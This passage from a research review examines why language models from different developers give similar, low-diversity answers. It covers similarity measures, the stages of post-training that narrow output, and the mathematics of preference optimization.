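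Part of that extra similarity could come from length, since the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to its first 500 characters and measured again, with a different embedding network and with a simple count of shared character sequences. The gap in similarity between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers hardly changed. But they didn't repeat this check for answers from different models, so the difference between 0.750 and 0.657 is less certain. The cut also left only the openings of most model answers, while the human answers stayed largely complete, and openings may be more formulaic than what follows.

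Their results also suggest that better models may give more similar answers. The better a model translated into a language, the more similar its repeated answers in that language were, compared with the human ones. The study didn't include the largest and newest commercial models, so we don't know whether this holds for them.

### Same idea or same form?

A high similarity score doesn't show what two texts have in common. They could make the same point, follow the same outline or just use the same stock phrases. Wenger and Kenett chose creativity tests with short, structured answers partly to avoid this problem. It is harder to avoid with full paragraphs.

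Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, separated some of these layers in two kinds of teaching text. They had six models write practice problems for 20 units of school mathematics and comment on student essays. For comparison, they used 1,477 problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. When comparing a model with people, they drew the same number of texts from each and left out any that were wrong or irrelevant.

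They then measured similarity in three ways. They counted shared sequences of words, compared embeddings, and sorted the texts by the kind of task they contained, such as computing a value or finding a mistake in someone's reasoning. All six models were more repetitive than people in both wording and embeddings. In the mathematics problems, embedding similarity was 41% to 112% higher for the models' texts than for the human texts.

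The researchers also replaced surface details with placeholders, so "Check spelling: 'assitance' should be 'assistance'" became an instruction to check the spelling of one placeholder and change it to another. This widened the gap with the teachers from 27–50% to 48–59%, because much of the apparent variety in the models' comments had come from the essays they quoted. If the models' comments were alike only in surface details, the gap should have narrowed.

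The similarity extends to substance. Requests for a mechanical fix, such as correcting a spelling, made up 48% of the teachers' comments and 73% of the models'. The models favored the same kind of comment as the teachers did, but more strongly, much as they named "oak" more often than the students did.

The comparison is probably less fair for mathematics than for essays. Curriculum authors plan the problems in a unit as a set and try not to repeat themselves, and Tan and colleagues also removed duplicates. A model that gets the same prompt many times in separate conversations has no access to the problems it has already written. For both tasks, the human texts also come from many authors, while each model is compared only with itself. The results therefore show that a single model has a narrow range in these tasks, but they don't measure how much variety a school would gain by using several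 models.

Longer answers can share a structure even when their content differs. *QUDsim* (2025) introduces a measure of how texts are organized and applies it to documents such as obituaries. Documents that different models wrote from different prompts were more alike in structure than obituaries that two people wrote for two different people. The facts in those obituaries must differ, so the shared part is something like a template.

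This affects how to read the scores of 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. If models share templates, a river metaphor and a thief metaphor may score 0.7 partly because both follow the same pattern. The stricter null would then include some of the homogeneity it was meant to isolate. This matters to anyone who cares about style, but the null is about right for someone who only needs a new idea.

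### Counting claims instead of comparing texts

For factual topics, researchers can avoid embedding scores by counting the distinct claims in a text. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy, nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, using 200 prompts for each topic. A model then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million single claims. Another program grouped two claims together if each implied the other, so different wordings of the same claim counted once.

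A plain count of groups would treat a claim that appears once like one that appears in every response. Wright and colleagues therefore used the Hill–Shannon diversity,

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where *p* is each group's share of all claims. A source that made *K* different claims equally often would score *K*. For the three answers with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 in the earlier example, *D* is about 2.6.

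The number of claims collected also matters, because a small sample misses many of the rare claims in a varied source. The researchers estimated how completely each sample covered its source and cut the samples down to the same level of completeness. As a baseline, they used up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic. Even with all of these pages kept, the search samples were usually less complete than the models' samples, so the search results should be more diverse than reported.

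The search results scored 3,110 on average, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 2,621. Most models scored much lower, typically about 940 without access to search results. Giving models passages from web pages raised their scores by about 660. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones. Diversity rose with newer releases in every family except Qwen, with especially large gains for GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3.

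That rise and the finding by Patel and colleagues that newer models' answers to a creativity test have become more alike can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Wright and colleagues measured how many different claims one model makes across 200 prompts, while Patel and colleagues compared different companies' models on the same task. Each model could make a wider range of claims even if all the models came to make the same ones.

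The search baseline also has many authors, so a single model might offer a narrower range of claims for the same reason that a single encyclopedia would. People vary their wording more than models do, so the program may have missed more matches among the web pages and overstated their diversity. A higher score isn't always better, since a page full of errors would also raise it. The comparison still shows that a person who reads several web pages will probably find a wider range of claims than one who asks a single model in several ways.

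### What a matched human sample would settle

Nearly every dispute in this section remains unresolved because one experiment is missing. It would give people and models the same prompts, ask for answers of the same length, and compare how similar people's answers are to each other with how similar different models' answers are to each other. Someone would also have to label the ideas in the answers, so that the result didn't depend only on embeddings.

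The experiment would show whether models use the river metaphor more often than people do. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. If 85% of people also chose it, the models would be reproducing a human habit. If the human share were closer to 30%, like the students' share for "oak", the models would have greatly narrowed the range of answers. The same data would show how much of the 0.7 for different ideas comes from the prompt and how much from the models' common style. It would also supply the missing comparison for the count of 8 models.

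It has become hard to find study participants who write their own answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but threw out the data because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 participants for finishing suspiciously fast or failing attention checks. They also used results from creativity tests that researchers had given in person before chatbots became common, but those results are public, and models may have trained on them. Researchers may need to have people answer new prompts in a room without internet access.

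## Where do the shared answers come from?

A model can lose variety without agreeing with other models, so the loss of variety and the agreement between different companies' models need separate explanations. Most companies release only the finished model, which doesn't show at which stage of training either one arose. A few also publish a copy from each stage, so researchers can compare the stages by asking every copy the same questions.

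### From base model to assistant

Parikh ran each one-word prompt 20 times on such copies and scored their answers against those of the 105 finished models. Two of the series are versions of OLMo. The third, Tülu 3, is a Meta base model that the Allen Institute post-trained itself. The table gives the surprisal in bits and, in brackets, how often the copy gave the panel's most common answer.

| Series | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
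|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |

Supervised fine-tuning moves models toward the common answers far more than any other training stage. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo, it accounts for 3.44 of the 3.73 bits of movement. In Tülu, the later stages move the model slightly away from those answers.

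Part of that move is just the base model learning to answer questions. If it follows "Name a tree" with another worksheet exercise, that text counts as a very unusual answer.

Parikh got around this by reading the models' probabilities directly. For each category, the test takes about six of the panel's most common answers and checks which one the model gives the highest probability. Guessing would pick the panel's favorite 17% of the time. Base models, which have had no post-training, picked it in 56% to 68% of the categories. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised the favorite's share of the probability among the candidates from 0.44 to 0.58.

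So in most categories the base model already ranked the shared answer first among the six candidates, and fine-tuning strengthened that tendency. In a third or more of the categories, the base model ranked a different candidate first. The test can't show whether a base model would have ranked an answer outside the six even higher.

By contrast, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo never said "serendipity" as a base model in 199 usable answers to "Pick a word". After supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%, and then it fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL. Parikh searched the fine-tuning data and found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million examples. Some of those examples teach the model to use software tools, including an imitation random-word generator that returns "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word.

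That explanation may be right, but nobody has tested it by retraining the model without those examples. The finished OLMo also produces the word far less often than the panel's 46%, so it is a poor guide to what happened at other companies.

### What base models say when they are cast as assistants

If the preferences are already in the base model, the right prompt should bring them out without any training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* by having three base models complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, and OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%.

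Four cheerful words produced much of the effect of post-training. The three models, each from a different developer, also agreed on some other topics. In all three, the most common image for doubt was a shadow, and for language it was a bridge. Their most common images for nostalgia differed, with a time machine in one, a blanket in another and a ghost in the third.

Some of a base model's habits may come from chatbot output rather than human writing. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that its training text already contained many assistant-style replies. Recent web text probably exposes any base model trained on it to some chatbot output, so part of what looks like a preference from pretraining may be copied from earlier chatbots.

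The researchers then tested whether fine-tuning can give a model a new favorite. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors that taught the format but avoided the test topics. That was enough for the model to show a clear favorite on four of the five topics. They then added one example per topic and trained again. When the example used the image the model already favored, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. An image that had ranked sixth reached only 1% to 12%. The model didn't pick up food images at all. After training on a metaphor that called time a sandwich, it still mostly said "river".

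Fortier and colleagues go too far in concluding that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. In their own follow-up, the model learned the sandwich example when they repeated it five to seven times. A real fine-tuning set can hold millions of examples, so a motif can easily recur far more often. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), for example, Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

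### Crystallization

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, compare this process to a liquid freezing into a crystal. At each training stage of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, they gave the model 15 tasks, each with a fixed set of valid answers, such as rolling a die or giving a random digit. They started the model's reply to each task in 100 different ways, including a drum roll and "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid answers per opening.

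In the base models, the distribution of digits depends on the opening. It peaks at 7 with one opening and at 1 with another. After supervised fine-tuning, the opening hardly matters, and all 100 distributions look much alike. They also resemble one that the base model had already produced, which Samanta and colleagues call the seed, after the small crystal around which a liquid solidifies.

To measure this, they define the distance between two distributions as the average squared difference between their probabilities, and the seed as the base distribution with the smallest average distance to the fine-tuned ones. They then compute

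r = (largest distance from the seed to a fine-tuned distribution) / (largest distance from the seed to a base distribution)

A ratio near 0 means that the fine-tuned distributions cluster closely around the seed, while the base distributions are scattered. The ratio drops sharply at fine-tuning. DPO and RL then shift probability toward the seed's most likely answers. By the end of training, the answers that make up the top 90% of the seed have about 1.43 times the probability they had in the base model for OLMo 2, and 1.28 times for Tülu 3.

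The researchers chose the seed with hindsight, by picking whichever of 100 varied distributions was closest to the fine-tuned model's. With that many to choose from, the closest will often be fairly close to any given target. A stronger test, which they leave for later, would name the seed before fine-tuning and then check whether the model matches it. Their most interesting result is that a seed from one family's base model also matches the other family after fine-tuning. This result calls for the same caution, because they again chose the seed for its closeness to the outcome, and the same institute built both post-training pipelines. For open-ended tasks such as naming a color, they couldn't recover the seed from their 100 openings.

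Even so, the collapse of 100 distributions into one is a large effect that doesn't depend on how one picks the seed. This collapse helps explain why a finished assistant gives the same answer no matter how the user phrases the request.

### Which stage removes the variety?

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* summarizes a study by Mingyi Liu that traces the loss of variety to DPO rather than to supervised fine-tuning, which preserved it. For 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness, all the answers had the same meaning after post-training.

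*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 comes in three versions that share a base model. Think learns to write out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The researchers measured variety as the average embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, across 15 tasks. The table shows how much variety each training stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's.

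| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct go through the same kinds of training in the same order, yet they lose their variety at different points because their data differs. Think's fine-tuning examples all come from two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's come from a wider range of sources. Instruct also starts from the fine-tuned Think model, so its fine-tuning restored some of the variety that Think had lost. "Supervised fine-tuning" is therefore too broad an explanation for the loss, since the effect depends on what the examples contain.

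Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On one programming test, only 38% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted just the correct programs. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained. RL-Zero's 93% also looks less impressive given the quality of its writing. A model acting as judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, while Think and Instruct won more than 97% of such comparisons.

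Writing out reasoning before the answer doesn't seem to narrow the range of Think's answers. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the final answers became no more varied on almost any task. Parikh found that among 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, doing so raised the average surprisal from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. This need not contradict the first result, because surprisal measures how far a model is from *other* models' answers. Reasoning may lead a model toward the conventional choice without changing how much its own answers vary. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

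### How preference training sharpens a favorite

DPO and many forms of RL have a mathematical reason to narrow answers. Training begins with a reference model, which gives answer *a* the probability π_ref(*a*), and a reward *r*(*a*) that says how good the answer is. Developers want a new distribution π that earns a high average reward without straying too far from the reference. They therefore maximize

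J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π_ref(a)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

At the best π, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise J. The derivative of J with respect to π(*a*) must therefore be the same for every answer:

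r(a) − β log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β = constant

Solving for π(*a*) gives

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

An answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO has the same optimum, but reaches it without training a separate reward model.

Suppose now that the people who rate answers like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and they use the base model's own log-probability as a measure of how familiar a text is. The reward becomes

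r(a) = r_true(a) + α log π_ref(a)

where *r*_true is the real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum turns the second term into a power of π_ref:

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(a)/β)

If all the answers are equally good, the quality factor cancels and only the power remains. Take three equally good answers with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and let α be twice β, which makes the exponent 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Sampling at a temperature of one third would give the same probabilities, but here the change is in the model and the user can't undo it. Two runs of the model would match 64% of the time instead of 38%.

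### Do raters really prefer familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public collection of replies that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The reply to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

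This is good evidence that raters favor probable text, but weaker evidence that they favor it *because* it is familiar. Two replies can be equally correct while one is clumsy or badly organized, and clumsy text is improbable too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text deliberately sampled to be improbable is often defective. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing.

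We can't put 0.57 into the formula to predict how much sharpening to expect. Zhang and colleagues estimated 0.57 from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole reply. The exponent also depends on β, which developers choose.

Models now do some of the rating as well, including for part of Instruct's DPO data. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds little sign that this makes each generation of judges favor predictable text more than the last. Post-training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely shifted their preferences as judges toward predictable writing.

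The optimum can be narrow even if raters have no such bias. When β is small, tiny differences in reward produce large differences in probability. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.05, the first becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the second, or 88% against 12%. If the rewards are equal, the formula preserves any imbalance in the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) argues on such grounds that the objective itself causes the narrowing, whichever algorithm is used to optimize it.

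*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that KL regularization *prevents* mode collapse. The two results are compatible because the proof guarantees only that no answer's probability falls to zero, so an answer's probability could still be one in a million. Olmo 3's RL stage has no KL penalty, so it lacks even that guarantee. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL term opposes.

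Typicality bias can't fully explain the shared answers, because the largest shift toward them came during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate examples and no raters compare answers. The bias could still enter at that stage indirectly, if the examples come from models that have already been through preference training.

### Why different companies get the same result

Sharpening makes two models agree more often only if they already favor the same answer, so something must give models from different companies similar rankings of answers before sharpening.

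Overlapping web text is the best-supported candidate explanation for shared answers like "oak". The base models in Parikh's study mostly ranked the panel's favorite first, and the three base models in Fortier's study shared some images before post-training. Tracing this agreement to web pages is still an inference, because Fortier and colleagues didn't examine the pretraining text. Their preliminary look also suggests that frequency alone doesn't predict which answers models favor. A direct test would train the same model separately on two collections with no documents in common, which is expensive.

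Preference data could also increase agreement between models even if companies don't share it. If people everywhere tend to like familiar text, ten companies that each collect their own ratings will all strengthen their base models' existing preferences. This would increase agreement where the base models already favor the same answer, but it wouldn't give them a common favorite otherwise.

Training on other models' outputs, known as distillation, can pass on a particular answer whether or not the student's base model favored it. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data openly includes text from Alibaba, DeepSeek and several generations of OpenAI's GPT models, so a single open model can inherit habits from three companies. Distillation seems a more natural explanation than web text for oddities such as "serendipity" or the lighthouse keeper's relatives, because the OLMo base model never produced "serendipity"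 but the fine-tuning data contained it.

Two DeepSeek models show that distillation alone doesn't explain the shared answers. According to Parikh, V3-0324 is a new post-training of the V3 base model that draws on outputs of the reasoning model R1. It gave the same word eight times out of eight in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2 was built from the same base and was also trained partly on synthetic reasoning text, but it repeated one word all eight times in only 7 categories and was the third most unusual model in the panel. At temperature 0 the gap between them shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55, so V3.2 differs mainly in how widely it spreads its answers. A company can evidently change a model a great deal after pretraining, even without aiming to make it more varied.

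The chat format, a template that marks who is speaking, may be another shared influence. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers make a model's stories and other free text less varied, even at high temperatures. That fits the effect of "Sure! Happy to help." on base models. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, adds that post-training concentrates probability most sharply near the start of a reply. A one-word answer is all start, so answers to questions like "Name a tree" may vary the least.

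### When fine-tuning makes answers more varied

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that more fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's answers further. The paper divides the model's matching probability, Σ p(*a*)², by the same figure for people. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as the people, and 2 means that it has half as many effective choices.

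Fine-tuning on people's answers to three large opinion surveys brought four small assistants close to human variety. The prompt described a demographic group and listed the answer options. Before training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After roughly 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. With fewer examples, the results could get worse first. The one model that had started close to human variety rose to 2.2 on an American survey before it recovered.

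When the same models wrote programs, two produced more varied solutions than human programmers and two produced less varied ones. Training on human solutions moved all four toward the human level, so this correction can reduce variety as well as increase it.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap can't stay large once a model has learned its target well. If *C* is the matching probability, then

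|C_people − C_model| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

so a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1. A small gap doesn't prove the reverse, since a model could be exactly as varied as people while favoring different answers.

This seems to contradict *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), which found that more fine-tuning examples made a model's output less varied. But fine-tuning passes on the variety of its examples, and the examples differed. Skobelev's data contained many people's answers to each question, while ordinary assistant data covers a narrower range than the web does. In a controlled test, Springer and colleagues trained models on about 200,000 short stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics, and the variety of the models' own stories followed that of the data. Researchers can collect the full range of human answers to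 a survey question, but nobody has thousands of people's replies to every open-ended request a chatbot might get.

### Training methods that keep variety

Several remedies change what training rewards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists methods that select good but rare replies for preference training, give unusual answers more weight, or reward novelty and surprise directly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. If two answers are equally good, the rarer one gets a larger reward each time it is sampled, until the two are equally likely. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. This suits tasks in which a checker can recognize a good answer. In open-ended writing, it would also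 spread probability over mediocre answers that the reward function scores too highly.

Springer and colleagues intervene earlier, during pretraining. They try to separate what a reply is about from how well it is written, so that fine-tuning can improve the writing without narrowing the subjects. A language model first adds short tags to the pretraining text, such as a topic, a location or the names of the people in it. A new model then learns to predict these tags along with the text. The fine-tuning examples also carry tags, but the model isn't trained to predict them at this stage, so the probabilities it assigns to different subjects stay close to what it learned from the web. When asked for a story, the model first generates a set of tags, perhaps Baghdad and a character's name, and then writes a story to fit them.

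The largest model trained with this method had 2.5 billion parameters. On stories that begin "Once upon a time", its average entropy across eight features, such as location and genre, was 8.30. An ordinary base model of the same size scored 8.56 before standard fine-tuning and 6.88 afterward, so the method closed about 85% of the gap between those two scores. Accuracy on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed within about a point on average at this size.

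The same Qwen model wrote the tags and judged the variety of the stories, so an independent judge would make the result more convincing. The experiment also measured variety only within one model. Models from different companies could each tell a wider range of stories and still tell the same one most often, if it is common in the web text they were trained on. The method also can't easily fix an existing model. When Springer and colleagues used the tags only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, the stories were not much more varied than with standard fine-tuning.

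## Can the shared answer be predicted before the models are asked?

Before asking a hundred models to "Name a vegetable", one could try to predict the most common answer, its share of the answers, or which models will give it. The most common answer is often easy to predict from other models' answers. Its share is harder to predict because a small change in wording can shift it a lot. Some models give the most common answer much more often than others, but their ranking depends partly on the task.

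### Which answer will win

Models usually don't settle on the word they are likely to have read most often. Parikh compared all the answers that any model gave in each of 96 categories, using a lexicon of word frequencies drawn from several large collections of text. The panel's most common answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 categories. "Potato" is about three times as frequent as "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables, while "carrot" made up 92%. Of the 122 words that models gave when asked to pick any word, "serendipity" ranks 113th by frequency.

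The test favored the frequency explanation, because it left out frequent words that no model gave and because the lexicon counts every sense of a word, so the count for "rose" includes the past tense of "rise". Still, a model that drew its answers in proportion to word frequency would give the panel's favorite 12% of the time on average, while the actual share is 63%. Frequency helps predict which words come up at all, but not which one the models give most often. Within a category, more frequent words tend to get more answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (1 would mean the same order).

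How often texts use a word as an example of its category might still matter. Texts may mention potatoes more often than carrots but use carrots more often as an example of a vegetable, and Parikh didn't count such uses.

Other models' answers are a far better guide. The table compares four ways of guessing the most common answer, all based on Parikh's data.

| Guess | Correct |
|---|---|
| The most frequent word among the answers | 14 of 96 |
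| The American students' favorite | 5 of 14 |
| The favorite of the 18 small, persona-tuned and search-based models | 82 of 96 |
| The same models' favorite about three months earlier | 29 of 31 |

The 18 models were predicting the favorite answer of the 87 models from established labs, so their own answers didn't help determine it. The three-month figure covers only models that were already in the panel, so it doesn't show that new models will give the same answers.

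A comparison with an earlier study is a better test of that. In November 2025, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models to name a car manufacturer, a color, a flower and nine other things. Parikh asked for the first three of these most of a year later, with different wording and mostly different models. "Toyota", "blue" and "rose" were the most common answers both times. Toyota's share went from 92% to 94%, blue's from 78% to 81%, and rose's from 71% to 93%. Predictions based on the earlier results would have been right about all three top answers but 22 points too low for rose's share.

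### How large its share will be

Word frequency doesn't help here either. Across categories, the winning word's frequency was almost unrelated to its share of the answers, with a rank correlation of 0.08.

The wording of the question can greatly affect the answers. Asking for "a precious stone" instead of a gemstone raised the share of "diamond" from 30% to 88%. With "gemstone", Parikh's panel also gave "sapphire" 27% of the time, "ruby" 21% and "emerald" 14%. Diamond's three-point lead could easily reverse, and "sapphire" had been ahead in July. Sometimes the wording changes the most common answer, as when dropping the instruction to answer in one word replaced Picasso with Vincent van Gogh.

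Concrete requests seem to concentrate answers more than open ones do. In Schipper's naming test, nine models answered each of ten briefs five times, giving ten names each time, for 450 names per brief. A word game with falling letters got 112 different names, and the heroine of a fantasy novel got 317. All nine models had at least one name in common for five of the briefs, but none for the heroine, a podcast, a support startup, a text-based dungeon game or an unspecified indie game.

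Schipper traces many of the names to nouns in the brief. Invoices lead to "Ledgerly", and a program that watches log files leads to "Spikewatch", which appeared in 31 of 45 runs. The brief for the dungeon game mentioned ASCII, a standard set of text characters, and the models offered a name containing "glyph" in 57 of 59 runs. A reader of the brief might therefore guess part of the name in advance, though Schipper found the pattern after seeing the answers and didn't test it on new briefs. Models can also favor one name when the brief is open. "Isolde" appeared in 35 of the 45 lists of names for the heroine, although the 317 full names look varied.

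### Which models will give it

Guessing the panel's favorite would be right for 79% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers but only 27% of Phi-4's. Heavily post-trained assistants from the major labs generally conform most, and lightly tuned models least. Parikh's surprisal scores, which are higher for more unusual answers, averaged 1.54 bits for models from the large American labs, 1.59 for those from Chinese labs, 2.33 for small open models, and 2.50 for models tuned to take on a persona. The models in these groups also differ in size and age, so the averages don't isolate the effect of post-training. The two DeepSeek models share a base but differ by 1.62 bits, which is better evidence that post-training matters.

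The ranking doesn't depend much on which other models are in the panel. When Parikh scored each model only against models from other families, the new ranking correlated at 0.993 with the original. Giving old and new models equal weight also made little difference.

A model whose unusual answers come from stable preferences is much easier to predict than one whose unusual answers come from random sampling. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 bits at the normal setting but 0.94 at temperature 0, the lowest score of any model in that run. Its first choices were conventional, and random sampling made it look original. Claude Fable 5 has stable favorites of its own. It named "gouda" as a cheese and "mango" as a fruit in all eight runs, so its earlier answers predict its next ones better than the panel's answers do.

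A model's place in the ranking doesn't carry over well to other tasks. In Magic Numbers' test of top-three recommendations, DeepSeek's V4 Flash agreed most with the other models and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed least, but in the census Haiku was the more conventional of the two. Magic Numbers also found that five Chinese models conformed more than six American ones, with average scores of 0.47 and 0.38, while the census shows almost no difference between the two countries. The panel is so small that if the Chinese models resemble each other, they would help form the consensus they are scored against.

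### Are newer models more conventional?

Parikh found that later releases tended to give more conventional answers within six lines of models (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek), 58 models in all. The rank correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 4% of the time.

But release order mixes large and small models. Gemini's score fell from 2.11 bits to 1.13 between 2.5 Pro and 3.6 Flash, and Flash is Google's faster, cheaper tier, so the fall could reflect the change of tier as much as the passage of time. When Parikh compared models only with others in the same size group, the correlation shrank to −0.12, well within what chance would produce.

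That weak average also combines model families that moved in opposite directions. GPT, Grok, Gemini Flash and the large Qwen models still became more conventional within their tiers. Claude did too at first, falling from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, but some later models (Opus 5 at 1.67, Fable 5 at 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98) became less conventional again. Others, including Sonnet 5 at 1.19 and Opus 5.5 at 1.35, stayed close to the usual answers. Without Claude, the correlation within tiers is −0.40, but Parikh chose to leave Claude out after seeing the data. These trends are a weak basis for forecasting the next release from any of these companies.

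Patel and colleagues found a clearer trend toward similarity when they used embeddings to compare longer answers. The average distance between answers fell steeply for creative uses of everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for 100 real requests from chatbot users. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period, and the distance fell every time, so the trend doesn't come from a few companies with many models. It could still come from changes in model size or answer length, which they didn't control for.

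Another difference is that Patel and colleagues compared models with others released at about the same time, while Parikh compared every model with one pool. New models could become more alike by settling on new favorite answers, which would show up in the Patel comparison but not necessarily in the Parikh one.

### Reasoning before answering

Parikh found that reasoning made answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models that let users turn it off. More thinking may therefore usually lead models toward the obvious answer.

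Ballestero and colleagues found the opposite when they added an instruction to "think thoroughly" to a plain request. Two runs of the same model then matched 45% of the time instead of 57%, and two different models matched 26% instead of 35%. But asking for more reasoning is a different change from turning it off, and the models differed too. The instruction may also imply that the first answer that comes to mind isn't good enough.

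The language a model reasons in could also matter. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models give more varied answers when they reason in a language other than English. The gain was larger for languages whose internal representations lie farther from those of English. So a user who knows only that reasoning is on can't tell how strongly the model will favor the usual answer.

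### Can models predict each other?

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how people can coordinate without communicating. Two people who win a prize only if they name the same side of a coin usually both say "heads", because it stands out. Economists call such an answer a focal point, or Schelling point. The game is a useful test for language models because they can succeed either through a shared habit or by working out what the other player will say.

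Ballestero and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. They gave 12 open questions to their 16 models, 50 times each, and to 301 people. One version of each question just asked for an answer. A second offered a reward for matching another player's answer, and a third for giving a different one. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models only read about a reward. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

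| Task | Two people | Two runs of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name anything | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Much of the models' success at matching comes from habit, since they already agreed often when nothing depended on it. The instruction to match raised agreement further, probably by more than the table suggests, because the two game versions also told models to think thoroughly and the plain version didn't. With that sentence added to the plain version, different models agreed 26% of the time, about half the 52% they reached when told to match.

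Telling the models to match also changed which answers they gave. When asked for any positive number, they mostly gave 7 or 42, and only 6% gave 1. When told to match, 79% gave 1. The share choosing "e", the most common letter in English text, rose from 8% to 50%. The most common answer changed on 6 of the 12 topics. A shared habit alone wouldn't produce these changes, so the models seem to use some estimate of what another player would choose. Asking models to match therefore can't be used to forecast their ordinary answers. For numbers, that method would give 1 when the right forecast is 7.

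A small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, shows the limits of this ability. It gave 75 short prompts to five reasoning models from different companies and told them to match each other exactly. On average, a pair of models matched on about 43% of the prompts. All five said "7" for a number between 1 and 10 and, more surprisingly, "pond" for a minor lake. They did worse on open prompts such as "An island", and when asked for an AI model, Grok 4 answered "Grok". The experiment didn't test the models without the instruction to match, so it can't show how much the instruction helped.

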